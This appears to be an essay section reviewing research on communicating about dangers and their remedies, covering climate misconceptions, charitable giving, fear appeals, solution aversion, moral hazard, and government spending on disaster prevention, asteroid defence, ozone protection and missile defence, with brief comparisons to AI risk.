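A causal explanation can help people judge remedies in a way that a vivid description can't, even if it is no more persuasive. For example, someone who knows how global warming happens can work out whether to ban spray cans or close coal-fired power stations, which they couldn't learn from a photograph of a flood.

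People usually have some theory of what causes a danger, even when nobody has taught them one. Researchers call a person's beliefs about a danger's causes, effects and remedies a mental model. The mental models approach to risk communication starts by finding out what these beliefs are. Researchers draw a diagram of the causes, effects and remedies that experts recognise. They then interview lay people using broad questions, such as "What factors, if any, might be changing our climate?", and compare the answers with the diagram to find mistakes. Next, they survey more people to learn how common each mistake is. The message can then concentrate on the mistakes most likely to lead to bad decisions, instead of teaching everything the experts know.

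The best-known application is *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (Bostrom, Morgan and colleagues, 1994). The people interviewed mostly already thought global warming was bad and highly likely, but they tended to confuse it with the loss of ozone high in the atmosphere. Many blamed spray cans and pollution in general, and some expected warming to cause skin cancer, which is an effect of ozone loss. When asked what to do, they typically suggested general pollution control and said little about carbon dioxide or energy use.

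It was an understandable mistake. Both problems involve invisible gases, sunlight and the upper atmosphere, and the ozone problem was easier to understand. The remedy also had some merit, since chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone, also trap heat. But the United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and banning the rest would have done nothing about carbon dioxide, the main cause of warming.

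The confusion lasted a long time, although estimates of how long depend on how researchers asked. Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues (2010), in *Now What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, gave well-educated people in 2009 the same survey that a similar group had taken in 1992. The later group rarely mentioned ozone loss as a cause of global warming. Yet *Large gaps found in public understanding of climate change* (2010) reports that in a national Yale study, large majorities of Americans still thought the ozone hole and spray cans caused global warming. The results may differ partly because the Yale sample was less educated on average. People may also agree with a wrong cause when a survey names it, even if they would never have suggested it.

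A mistaken belief about how a harm happens can go with more support for the right policy. *Indiscriminate, irrelevant, and sometimes wrong* (Fleming, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) drew on 77 interviews and two national surveys, of 1,013 and 1,820 people. On average, believing that problems such as air pollution and ozone loss cause climate change went with a 25% higher probability of supporting cuts to carbon emissions, which would help, even after controlling for political ideology and general knowledge of climate change. Believing that natural variation is a major cause went with a 7% lower probability of support.

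These are correlations, and they may arise because people who worry about the environment in general blame every kind of pollution and support every kind of environmental policy. Still, it seems to matter whether a false belief blames human pollution or nature, because only the first suggests that people can do something. Campaigners interested only in stated support might be tempted to leave the ozone mistake uncorrected, but it would cause problems later, when supporters had to choose between policies, or when they heard that the ozone layer was recovering and assumed that the climate was too.

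People may also misunderstand how AI would cause harm. Films often show a machine that becomes conscious and turns against its makers. Someone who thinks this is the danger may stop worrying on hearing that current models are not conscious, although the argument about loss of control doesn't depend on consciousness. Misuse is a real danger, but someone who thinks it is the only one will probably favour identity checks on users and stricter penalties for criminals, neither of which would help with a model that had learned the wrong aims in training.

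## Does having a workable remedy make people readier to act?

People can understand a danger well and still do nothing because they can't see what would help. Charities face this problem constantly. Someone who gives ten dollars to fight world poverty has little idea what the money achieved, but a donor who buys a mosquito net knows that a family will probably sleep under it. Describing the remedy in detail might therefore raise money, even though describing the victim seems to do very little.

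### Clean water and mosquito nets

In *The donor is in the details*, Cryder, Loewenstein and Scheines (2013) tested this in three experiments. In the first, they recruited 119 adults in a shopping area of an American city and paid them $2 each. Participants could give any of this money to Oxfam, or add more of their own. Half read that Oxfam provides a broad range of aid to people across the globe. The other half read about one example of its work, making sure villagers in West Africa have clean water. People who read the general description gave an average of $0.48, and those who read about the water gave $0.88 (d = 0.38).

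The second experiment, with 94 people in the same area, compared two charities. People offered the general description of Oxfam gave $0.40 on average. People offered Nothing But Nets, which supplies bed nets to protect African families from malaria, gave $0.74 (d = 0.42). This comparison is less clean because the charities differ in more than how specific they are. Some people may have thought nets were a better use of money.

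The third experiment used hypothetical donations, but it had the best design. All 197 participants, recruited online, read about Oxfam. One group read no details, another read that Oxfam provides people with access to clean water, and a third read the same sentence with "bottled" in place of "clean". An earlier test had shown that people thought bottled water would do less good.

| Description of Oxfam | Average hypothetical gift | How easily people could picture the use of a gift | Perceived impact |
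|---|---|---|---|
| No details | $7.54 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Clean water | $10.25 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Bottled water | $6.95 | 4.6 | 5.1 |

People could picture bottled water just as easily as clean water, but they offered no more for it than for Oxfam in general. Vividness alone was apparently not enough, and donors also needed to think the gift would do some good, which researchers call perceived impact. This could also explain why people in the research on victims cared about the proportion of a group they could save.

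These findings warrant some caution. In each of the first two experiments, Cryder and colleagues asked two questions about impact, but the details clearly affected the answers to only one, and it was a different one each time. They also asked after people had donated, so those who gave more may have justified their gift by saying it mattered. This reverse explanation fitted the data somewhat less well in a statistical check, but the check couldn't rule it out.

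The experiments were also small. If the true effect is a d of 0.4, experiments of these sizes would have had roughly a 57%, 47% and 62% chance of detecting it. All three would then succeed only about one time in six:

0.57 × 0.47 × 0.62 ≈ 0.17

That is not absurdly unlikely, but it suggests that luck helped, and the true effect is probably smaller than these results imply.

A related test was less encouraging. In *Look Behind Me!*, Caserotti, Vacondio and colleagues (2022) showed 474 Americans an appeal for a fund to help local hospitals cope with COVID-19. The appeal pictured a patient sitting on a bed in front of a lot of medical equipment, a little, or a blank background. People who saw a lot of equipment thought the hospital was better prepared than people who saw a little, but they did not offer more money. The correlation between the amount of equipment and the size of the hypothetical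 gift was −0.003.

Caserotti and colleagues did find an indirect path. More equipment made the hospital seem better prepared, and this went with higher perceived impact, more motivation and larger gifts. However, the later steps are only correlations between people's answers, as in the experiments that explained global warming. The picture was also an odd way to show a remedy, because a room full of equipment might suggest that the hospital spends money well or that it doesn't need more money.

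Donors may respond differently to a description of a remedy and to evidence that it works. In some letters to previous donors, the anti-poverty charity Freedom from Hunger replaced part of an emotional story with a paragraph about scientific research on the charity's impact. This made no difference to the average donation, but people whose last gift had been large gave more and people whose last gift had been small gave less. Perhaps the small donors mainly wanted to express sympathy, and the research distracted them from that.

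Perceived impact can also differ a lot from real impact. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, a registered report with 1,403 American participants, Chan and Feldman (2025) confirmed an earlier finding that people prefer charities that seem to waste less (d = 0.70). Donors often regard administrative costs as waste, although a charity can't deliver nets without paying someone to organise the delivery. Cryder and colleagues suspected that details about such costs would reduce donations. A funder who wants a visible product may therefore prefer a device to the inspectors who would make it useful.

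Details about remedies look more promising than details about victims. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports five experiments in which identifying victims made people feel more but not give more. Donations did increase with unit asking, in which people first say how much they would give to help one child and then how much they would give for the whole group. The first question gives donors a price for a specific piece of help, which they seem to use when they consider the larger number. Impact doesn't explain everything, though, since *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* found that how well people could picture the recipients also mattered.

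### Frightening people who have a way out

Health campaigners have dealt with a similar question for decades. A fear appeal is a message meant to scare people into acting, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, an influential theory of when these messages work.

In this model, people first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they then consider whether the recommended action would reduce the danger (response efficacy) and whether they could do it (self-efficacy). People who are confident about both try to deal with the danger, while those who aren't try to deal with their fear by avoiding the subject, deciding that the message exaggerates, or getting annoyed with whoever sent it.

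In an experiment on HIV, for example, all participants read about the same threat, but only some were offered a convincing remedy. Those participants read that they could prevent infection by using a condom, while the others read that infection was possible even with one.

If the strong form of this theory is right, frightening people without offering a remedy is worse than leaving them alone. That would be a serious problem for anyone warning about a danger nobody yet knows how to prevent.

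*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) combined the experiments available at the time and broadly supported the theory. Behaviour changed most when a message was very frightening and also gave people confidence in the recommended response. People reacted most defensively to frightening messages that gave them little of that confidence.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) used far more data, from 248 samples and 27,372 people. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction by an average of d = 0.29. The effect was about twice as large when the message included a statement about either kind of efficacy (0.43) as when it didn't (0.21). If one person who saw the frightening message were paired at random with one from the comparison group, the first would be closer to the campaign's goal about 62% of the time with an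 efficacy statement and 56% without one.

Including a remedy helped, but messages without one still worked a little. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average, which contradicts the strong form of the theory. This is compatible with Witte and Allen's findings on defensive reactions, since someone can resent a warning about smoking and still smoke a little less.

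An average can also hide bad results in particular cases. Wong and Cappella's 2009 study of smokers, part of the same data, found that a more threatening message strongly increased intentions to quit when it came with strong efficacy information (d = 0.81, with 278 people). When the efficacy information was weak, the more threatening message made no difference (d = −0.01, with 277 people). A few much smaller studies found negative effects when efficacy was low.

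Making a message more frightening does not make up for the lack of a remedy. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05), although this estimate is quite uncertain.

Comparisons between studies can mislead, because messages that mention a remedy may also differ in other ways. For example, Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals worked better for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for repeated ones, such as exercising (the effect sizes were again 0.43 and 0.21). If vaccination experiments are also more likely to mention that the vaccine works, some of the apparent benefit of efficacy statements may come from how easy the action is.

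A later meta-analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), separated the two kinds of efficacy. It looked only at intentions and behaviour, in 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. The table gives the average effect of a fear appeal with and without each kind of efficacy statement.

| Statement in the message | d when present | d when absent |
|---|---|---|
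| Any efficacy statement (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| "This action works" (Bigsby and Albarracín) | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| "You can do it" (Bigsby and Albarracín) | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Telling people that an action works seems to help, but telling them they can do it has no detectable added effect. This is convenient for anyone promoting a buildable remedy, because they can focus on explaining that the remedy works. The finding is tentative, though, because only one of the 84 papers had an experiment that varied self-efficacy (believing you can do the action) separately from response efficacy (believing the action works). Most of the evidence about self-efficacy therefore comes from comparing different studies.

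Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at the 15 papers in which researchers experimentally varied efficacy information. The effect was much larger, with a d of 0.79. But some of those experiments compared a message saying that the action works with one saying that it doesn't, which is a bigger contrast than a campaign creates by adding a sentence about a remedy. The experiments also included only 2,166 people in total.

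The biggest problem is applying these findings outside health, the subject of 80% of the messages. In the 11 comparisons about the environment, fear appeals had an average effect of just 0.06. The earlier meta-analysis put the effect for environmental and social topics at 0.24, with a range from 0.02 to 0.45. Fear appeals may still work there, but there is much less reason to expect a large effect.

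The environment might be different because individuals can do little to fix it themselves. Someone who fears tetanus can get vaccinated that afternoon and is then protected, but someone who fears climate change can't build a power station, and giving up their car would barely affect the temperature. They have to believe that a policy would work and that their vote, donation or phone call would make its adoption more likely. Loss of control of AI is similar, since ordinary people can't train a safer model themselves. Direct tests of fearful and hopeful messages about AI are therefore a better guide than experiments about dentists and seat belts.

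### Doubting the problem because of the remedy

Besides affecting what people do about a danger, a remedy might affect whether they believe the danger is real. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay named this possibility in *Solution Aversion* (2014). They suspected that many American conservatives doubted climate science because they disliked the policies usually proposed in response.

In their best-known experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees over the century. They also read about a remedy, either government regulation, such as a tax on emissions, or green technology developed by the free market. Of the Republicans who read about regulation, 22% thought temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% of those who read about the market remedy. Democrats' answers did not depend on which remedy they read about.

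This result is striking because the evidence about the climate was identical and a policy's popularity has no bearing on the temperature. In another experiment, people who favoured gun control played down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws, so the effect isn't limited to conservatives.

The gap between 22% and 55% may exaggerate the effect. Those figures are the shares of people whose estimates were above 3.2 degrees, so if many estimates were already close to that cut-off, a small change in the average could move a lot of people across it. Participants may also have been less irrational than the name "solution aversion" implies. Someone who reads a climate forecast next to a call for a carbon tax might reasonably wonder whether the person presenting it has an agenda. If the problem is distrust of the presenter, someone they trust could propose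 the same tax without making them doubt the forecast.

Later experiments have used geoengineering as the remedy. Geoengineering is deliberately altering the climate, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and it should appeal more to people who dislike limits on industry. In *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015), Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. People who had read about geoengineering disagreed less along cultural lines about whether a study of climate change was valid, which is roughly what Campbell and Kay would predict.

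Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues got a different result in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (2019). In their American experiment, reading about geoengineering did not make conservatives any less sceptical that humans are changing the climate. Neither study is an exact repeat of the 2014 experiment, and people may not see geoengineering as a market solution. Still, because the results conflict, campaigners shouldn't expect a more congenial remedy to more than double belief in a danger.

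Solution aversion would still matter even if the effect were a fraction of its original size, because it affects people who currently reject the problem. The choice of remedy also partly determines who will accept that the problem is real. Proposing a new government agency might make libertarians doubt a danger, and proposing to trust companies' own technology might make people who dislike those companies doubt it. A campaign that needs both groups would have to test its remedy on both.

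### Does an easy fix weaken support for a hard one?

A remedy that people like can also make them less ready to act. A technological fix is a device that reduces a social problem without requiring people or institutions to change much. If people expect one, they may see less need for laws or sacrifices. Researchers often call this moral hazard, after the tendency of insured people to take less care.

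Most of the experiments are about climate change, because some proposed technologies would allow people to keep burning fossil fuels for longer. For example, machines could remove carbon dioxide from the air, or power stations could burn plants and bury the carbon. Few people know much about these technologies, so researchers can tell some participants about them and see whether their support for cutting emissions falls.

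Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues studied 984 American adults in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (2017). People who learned about carbon removal in general, about machines that capture carbon from the air, or about burning plants and burying the carbon tended to see climate change as less of a threat, which in turn went with less support for policies to cut emissions. This pattern was stronger among conservatives. Reading about planting forests did not have this effect, and it increased conservatives' support for cutting emissions.

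This is only moderate evidence of moral hazard. The loss of support was indirect, so the evidence for it is partly correlational, and in some cases a direct effect in the opposite direction partly offset the loss.

An experiment with real money found the opposite. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz gave more than 650 people in Germany the chance to pay for cuts in carbon emissions. People who had learned about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere paid for more cuts than people who hadn't. They seem to have seen the technology as a threat in its own right. They may have reasoned that the situation must be bad if scientists were considering something so drastic, and that cutting emissions would make its use less likely. The study by Kahan and colleagues also found that people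 who had read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change.

How writers describe geoengineering probably explains some of the disagreement. Raimi and colleagues found that presenting it as a major solution made people worry less about climate change, which reduced their support for cutting emissions. Presenting it as disastrous also reduced support. This is harder to explain, but frightened readers may have decided that every option was hopeless.

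The clearest evidence that an easy remedy can displace a hard one concerns a policy rather than a device. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein ran six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Some participants could support only a carbon tax. Others could also support a scheme that would sign households up for green electricity unless they opted out. The scheme would cut emissions much less than the tax, but offering it reduced support for the tax. The researchers thought the scheme gave people false hope that the problem could be solved at almost no cost.

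These experiments all measure what people say or pay within minutes of reading something. Moral hazard in politics could work differently. An oil company might promote carbon capture for ten years to delay regulation, and no short experiment would detect the effect. A cheap first step could also build up an industry and a group of voters who then want more. We can't learn from these experiments which is more common.

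### Choosing a remedy to promote

Advocates often have to decide whether to promote a modest remedy that people will accept or to hold out for a stronger one. Suppose the modest remedy would remove 10% of a danger and would happen only if they promoted it. A stronger measure would remove a further 60%, but promoting the modest remedy makes the stronger one less likely. It is worth promoting the modest remedy as long as the chance of getting the stronger one falls by less than about 17 percentage points:

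0.10 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.17

That is a very large fall, and the experiments on carbon removal don't suggest one of that size. But if the modest remedy removes only 1% of the danger, a fall of less than two points is enough to make promoting it a mistake. Moral hazard is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid remedies that barely work than to avoid partial remedies that do work.

For AI, the numbers in this calculation are mostly guesses. Polls can show that people like the idea of an off switch for AI systems, but not how much danger it would remove or whether its supporters would then lose interest in stricter rules. An advocate who can't roughly estimate how much a device would help can't tell whether promoting it would do more good than harm.

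The evidence suggests that people can be told about a remedy's limits without becoming less ready to act, even though fear appeals work better when people believe the response is effective. In the 17 comparisons where a frightening message cast doubt on the recommended action, Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.23, no worse than the 0.18 for messages that didn't discuss whether the action worked. When Hagmann and colleagues told people how little the green electricity scheme would achieve, and that the tax would cost less than they might expect, the scheme no longer reduced support for the tax. People supported the scheme just as much as before.

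## Why have governments paid for some preventive projects and not others?

Governments pay for most large-scale prevention, and the politicians who run them want to be re-elected. In the United States, prevention doesn't seem to win votes, even though the experiments on fear appeals suggest that people support a remedy once they believe it works.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 American counties with how those counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They looked at changes within each county, so lasting differences between counties could not distort the results. When a county received more disaster relief, the president's party did better there at the next election, gaining about one vote for every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness, such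 as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes.

From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. That looks like a bad bargain. Healy and Malhotra estimated that an extra dollar of preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage within one four-year election cycle. A levee lasts longer than that, but it wears out, and the money could have earned interest elsewhere. They assumed 4% interest and 6% wear a year, or 17% and 26% over four years, which gives a total benefit of about $15 for each dollar:

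7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ 15

The $7.37 estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average, and the next project might be less useful than those the government had already chosen. Even the bottom of the range is more than the dollar spent. The US Chamber of Commerce similarly estimates that each dollar saves $13, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026).

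Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic, but voters did not respond more to disaster relief in an election year than to relief a year or two earlier. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as compensation for ruined crops. Money for clearing debris, which helps a whole town, won no more votes than flood control did. Nearly all preparedness spending also benefits people collectively, so voters may simply prefer direct payments.

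Voters may also like prevention more than election results suggest. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 Americans. Of these, 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, while others had refused. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

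Results from actual referendums are similar. Gilens and colleagues found 11 since 1990 in which state legislatures had asked voters to approve a disaster preparedness measure. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all referendums that state legislatures put to voters. The sample is small, and some of these votes followed a recent disaster, but there is no sign that voters dislike paying for preparedness.

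Both studies could be right. Survey respondents were told what each governor had spent. Outside the survey, voters see disaster relief on the news and in their bank accounts, but they rarely hear about a flood that a levee prevented. They can therefore support prevention when asked about it and still rarely notice it otherwise.

A disaster makes prevention a higher priority for the public, but perhaps not for long. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, according to Healy and Malhotra, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, which probably explains some, but not most, of the fall.

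### Ready solutions and sudden events

Since attention fades so quickly, it helps to have a plan ready. The political scientist John Kingdon made this point in his 1984 theory of how ideas reach the political agenda. He described three mostly separate "streams": problems that people have noticed, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and the public mood. Major change becomes possible when all three meet during a brief "policy window".

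Specialists often need to prepare a solution before politicians want one, because attention tends to move to another problem before anyone could design a policy from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). As a result, most opportunities to act pass unused. The strongest proposals are also technically viable and easy to carry out, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026).

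This seems to favour buildable remedies, but a well-drafted bill can also be a ready solution. The theory is also better at describing past successes than at predicting new ones, because a policy window is much easier to recognise after a law has passed.

Some windows open because of a focusing event, a sudden, widely noticed event that draws political attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to Birkland, public outrage at the visible damage from the tanker Exxon Valdez's 1989 oil spill off Alaska ended 14 years of deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose effects were much harder to see, had less concrete results.

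That fits the idea that vivid harm produces action. However, nuclear power was already highly polarised, and vivid harm such as an oil-covered seabird might not have changed that. Birkland (2018) also warned against assuming that a focusing event hastens policies that address the real problem. The same warning applies to the AI incident of 2026.

### When a device is enough

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, popularised the idea of the technological fix in 1966. Persuading millions of people to use less water, for example, is slow and may not work, but a government can decide to build a desalination plant after persuading far fewer people. Weinberg was fairly optimistic about such fixes, and even suggested that the hydrogen bomb was a fix for war because it made starting a war so dangerous. He accepted that technological fixes often leave the underlying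 problem in place.

Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson tried to say when fixes work in a 2008 article in *Nature*. They thought a fix was promising if it met three conditions:

- The technology itself contains most of the link between cause and effect, so it works in much the same way wherever people use it.
- People can agree on how to tell whether it has worked.
- Researchers can improve a core technique that already exists, instead of having to invent one.

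Vaccines do well on all three criteria. A vaccine works in a rich country's hospital and in a village clinic, and doctors can measure its effect by counting infections. Teaching children to read does badly on them, because the results depend on the teacher, the child and the school, and experts disagree about the best method.

Sarewitz and Nelson's conditions concern whether a device will solve a problem, not whether a government will pay for it. The answer to that second question is quite different for asteroids, the ozone layer and missile defence.

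### Asteroids

In 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which could cause a global disaster. NASA did it in 12 years, according to Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi*. In 2005 Congress told the agency to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020. This time Congress provided very little money at first, and NASA missed the deadline.

NASA's annual budget for planetary defence later grew from a few million dollars to around $150 million in 2022. One likely reason is the meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. But the budget had already started to grow before then and kept growing for years afterwards, so this focusing event can't be the whole explanation.

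The deflection test, DART, cost about $325 million and meets Sarewitz and Nelson's conditions very well. Its result was clearer than those of most government programmes. NASA needed the crash to change the time Dimorphos took to orbit its larger companion by at least 73 seconds, and the crash shortened the orbit by about 32 minutes, a change astronomers could measure with ground-based telescopes.

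Asteroid monitoring is popular with Americans. In a Pew Research Center survey of 10,329 American adults, 60% called monitoring asteroids that could hit Earth a top priority for NASA, including 64% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans (Kennedy and Tyson, 2023, *Americans' Views of Space*). Only 9% said that it was not too important or that NASA shouldn't do it. By comparison, 12% called sending astronauts to the Moon a top priority, and 11% called sending them to Mars one.

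NASA's budget doesn't match the public's priorities. The agency requested $138 million for planetary defence in 2023, about half of one percent of its total request of $25.4 billion (Melamed, Rao and colleagues 2023, *Popular Impact*). Its programme to return astronauts to the Moon is costing tens of billions. Public opinion may have made asteroid defence safe for politicians to support, but it didn't determine how much they spent.

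Public support for asteroid monitoring also did not rise noticeably after DART. In 2018, before the test, 62% had called it a top priority. Support for seven of the eight other NASA tasks in the survey fell by at least five points over those years, so DART might have prevented a similar fall. The question was also about monitoring asteroids rather than deflecting them.

Expecting an impact does not seem to be why people support asteroid defence. Melamed and colleagues cite a survey in which people ranked an asteroid impact second least likely of 100 possible dangers. Based on the availability heuristic, we would expect a higher ranking, because so many films have made the danger familiar. But when Melamed and colleagues surveyed people in the United States and Britain, those who exaggerated the danger wanted to spend more, so judged likelihood may still play some part.

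Respondents also cared about the remedy. They preferred missions that launched early, involved several countries and rammed the asteroid instead of using nuclear explosives. On average, they gave about 10.5% of a hypothetical disaster budget to planetary defence, which is a large share for a danger they thought so unlikely, although people are often more generous with hypothetical budgets than with real ones.

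Congress has sometimes been more willing than NASA to fund the search for asteroids. In 2022, NASA's leaders were struggling with the cost of other missions and requested only $40 million of the $170 million that NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids, needed for the following year. Congress gave it $90 million. Members of both parties could safely support the telescope because no industry stood to lose from it.

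### Does asteroid defence get enough money?

A danger can attract public attention and still get too little money. Economists have tried to estimate the right amount to spend from how much people will pay to reduce other risks of death.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the value that governments place on preventing a death to AI risk. US government agencies typically set that value at $10 million or more. At $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per person ($85,000). If the danger is spread over the next two decades, this could justify spending around 5% of GDP a year, provided the spending works well enough.

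A rough version of Jones's model allows for how well the spending works:

spending on prevention ÷ other consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or 1.8%

The effectiveness figure means that spending 1% more would reduce the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The risk is a 1% chance of extinction, and 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. In most of the cases Jones considered, optimal spending in the full model was at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even with no value placed on future generations.

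However, nobody knows how effective the spending would be, and in the model, the best amount to spend is zero when the risk is low and the money would achieve little. Actual spending is about 0.03% of what Jones thought could be justified, according to a column in DT Next.

The economist Judith Chevalier agreed with Jones that society should invest significantly, but doubted that governments would behave as the model recommends. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, used asteroids as a check, because governments have already decided how much to spend on them. Her calculation starts with the annual chance of a collision that would devastate the United States:

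1/700,000 + (0.02 × 1/20,000) ≈ 2.4 in a million

The first term is the chance that an asteroid big enough to threaten civilisation hits anywhere on Earth. The second is the chance that a smaller "city-killer" hits the United States, which covers about 2% of the Earth's surface. Chevalier guessed that American efforts had halved this risk. Over ten years, that removes about a 12-in-a-million chance of disaster. Multiplied by 340 million Americans, it saves about 4,100 lives on average. She put the total cost, generously, at $3 billion:

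$3 billion ÷ 4,100 lives ≈ $0.75 million per life

Jones's comparable benchmark is $7.5 million, which is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, minus a quarter because the catastrophe would come ten years later. By this measure, the United States acted as if a life were worth only a tenth of what its agencies usually assume, so even a danger with a vivid harm, a simple mechanism and a tested remedy looks badly underfunded.

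I would be cautious about that conclusion if it depended on these inputs alone, because two of them matter a great deal.

Chevalier's total treats a city-killer asteroid that lands in the United States as if it killed everyone in the country. The 1-in-700,000 figure is also the average rate for asteroids about a kilometre wide, and NASA had found 90% of those by 2010, before most of the spending in question. None of the asteroids it found is on course to hit Earth this century, so only about a tenth of that risk remained.

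| Assumptions | American lives saved over ten years | Implied value of a life |
|---|---|---|
| Chevalier's | About 4,100 | $0.75 million |
| Leave out city-killers, which would add very few deaths | About 2,400 | $1.2 million |
| Also allow for the large asteroids NASA had already found | About 240 | $12 million |

On the last set of assumptions, the United States spent more than enough to protect its own citizens. But the same spending protected all 8 billion people on Earth, at a cost of about $0.5 million per life, so the world probably spends too little. Chevalier found that Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States and that other countries spend almost nothing. If each country hopes another will pay, describing the asteroid threat more vividly won't help much.

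Chevalier expected both problems to be worse for AI. The public has no agreed probability for judging whether spending is adequate, and a country that restricts AI gives up income that its rivals could earn. When she wrote in September 2025, Congress and the president had maintained funding for planetary defence in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

A country that can push an asteroid away from Earth might also learn to push one towards it. The political scientist Daniel Deudney considers this risk serious enough that he wants humanity to give up most activities in space for several centuries, according to The Space Review's *Why we are so scared of space*.

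*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* makes a good case that asteroids would be poor weapons. An attacker has to hit the Earth, while a defender only has to make the asteroid miss. The attack would also be slow and hard to hide, and anyone capable of it could get other weapons of mass destruction more cheaply. The risk of such an attack is probably small, but the risk of a natural asteroid impact is also small.

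### The ozone layer

Protecting the ozone layer was politically harder, because companies were making money from the chemicals that damaged it. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone above Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Satellite maps made the thinned region look like a hole. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase out these CFCs.

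The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in 2000 that the ozone hole caught the public's attention because it resembled something familiar from films and games, a protective shield with a hole that lets deadly rays through. Climate change had no equivalent image. The ozone hole also seemed immediate and relevant to everyday life, since anyone could imagine getting skin cancer.

Ungar's explanation of public concern is plausible, but the image can't explain all the policy. The American ban on most CFC spray cans came seven years before the British discovery of the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the Montreal negotiators didn't take the hole into account because scientists hadn't yet established its cause. The image may have contributed more to the stricter rules that followed.

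Substitutes also mattered, although not quite as Kingdon's theory would suggest. Replacing CFCs in spray cans was easy because other propellants were cheap, but replacing them in refrigerators was harder. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. The substitutes were plausible but not ready, and the treaty gave companies a reason to finish developing them.

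American producers had opposed regulation for years, but in 1986 their main lobby group accepted international limits. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and it could hope to sell the replacements. The European Community, where Britain and France had large producers, resisted deep cuts for longer. Europeans could see the same pictures of the ozone hole, so commercial interests explain the delay better than imagery does.

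In 2007, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and emphasised their costs and benefits. The table shows the estimates he cited for the United States.

| Treaty | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | About $3.6 trillion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | $12 billion | $325 billion |

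On these figures, the ozone treaty was worth about 170 times its cost, and it would have been worthwhile even if no other country had joined. The climate treaty cost 27 times its benefits. Both estimates are debatable, especially because they depend on how much value economists give to harms many decades away. But even big errors would not close a gap this large, and it gives a simple reason for the United States to join one treaty and not the other.

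### Missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". A shield over a country is easy to picture, and supporters of his Strategic Defense Initiative ran a television advertisement in which a child's crayon drawing showed missiles bouncing off a dome.

Congress gave the Strategic Defense Initiative roughly $30 billion over its first decade, although many physicists doubted that it could work and thousands of academic scientists pledged to refuse its money. It never produced a shield in space against missiles. Some supporters credit it with a different benefit, putting pressure on the Soviet Union in arms negotiations.

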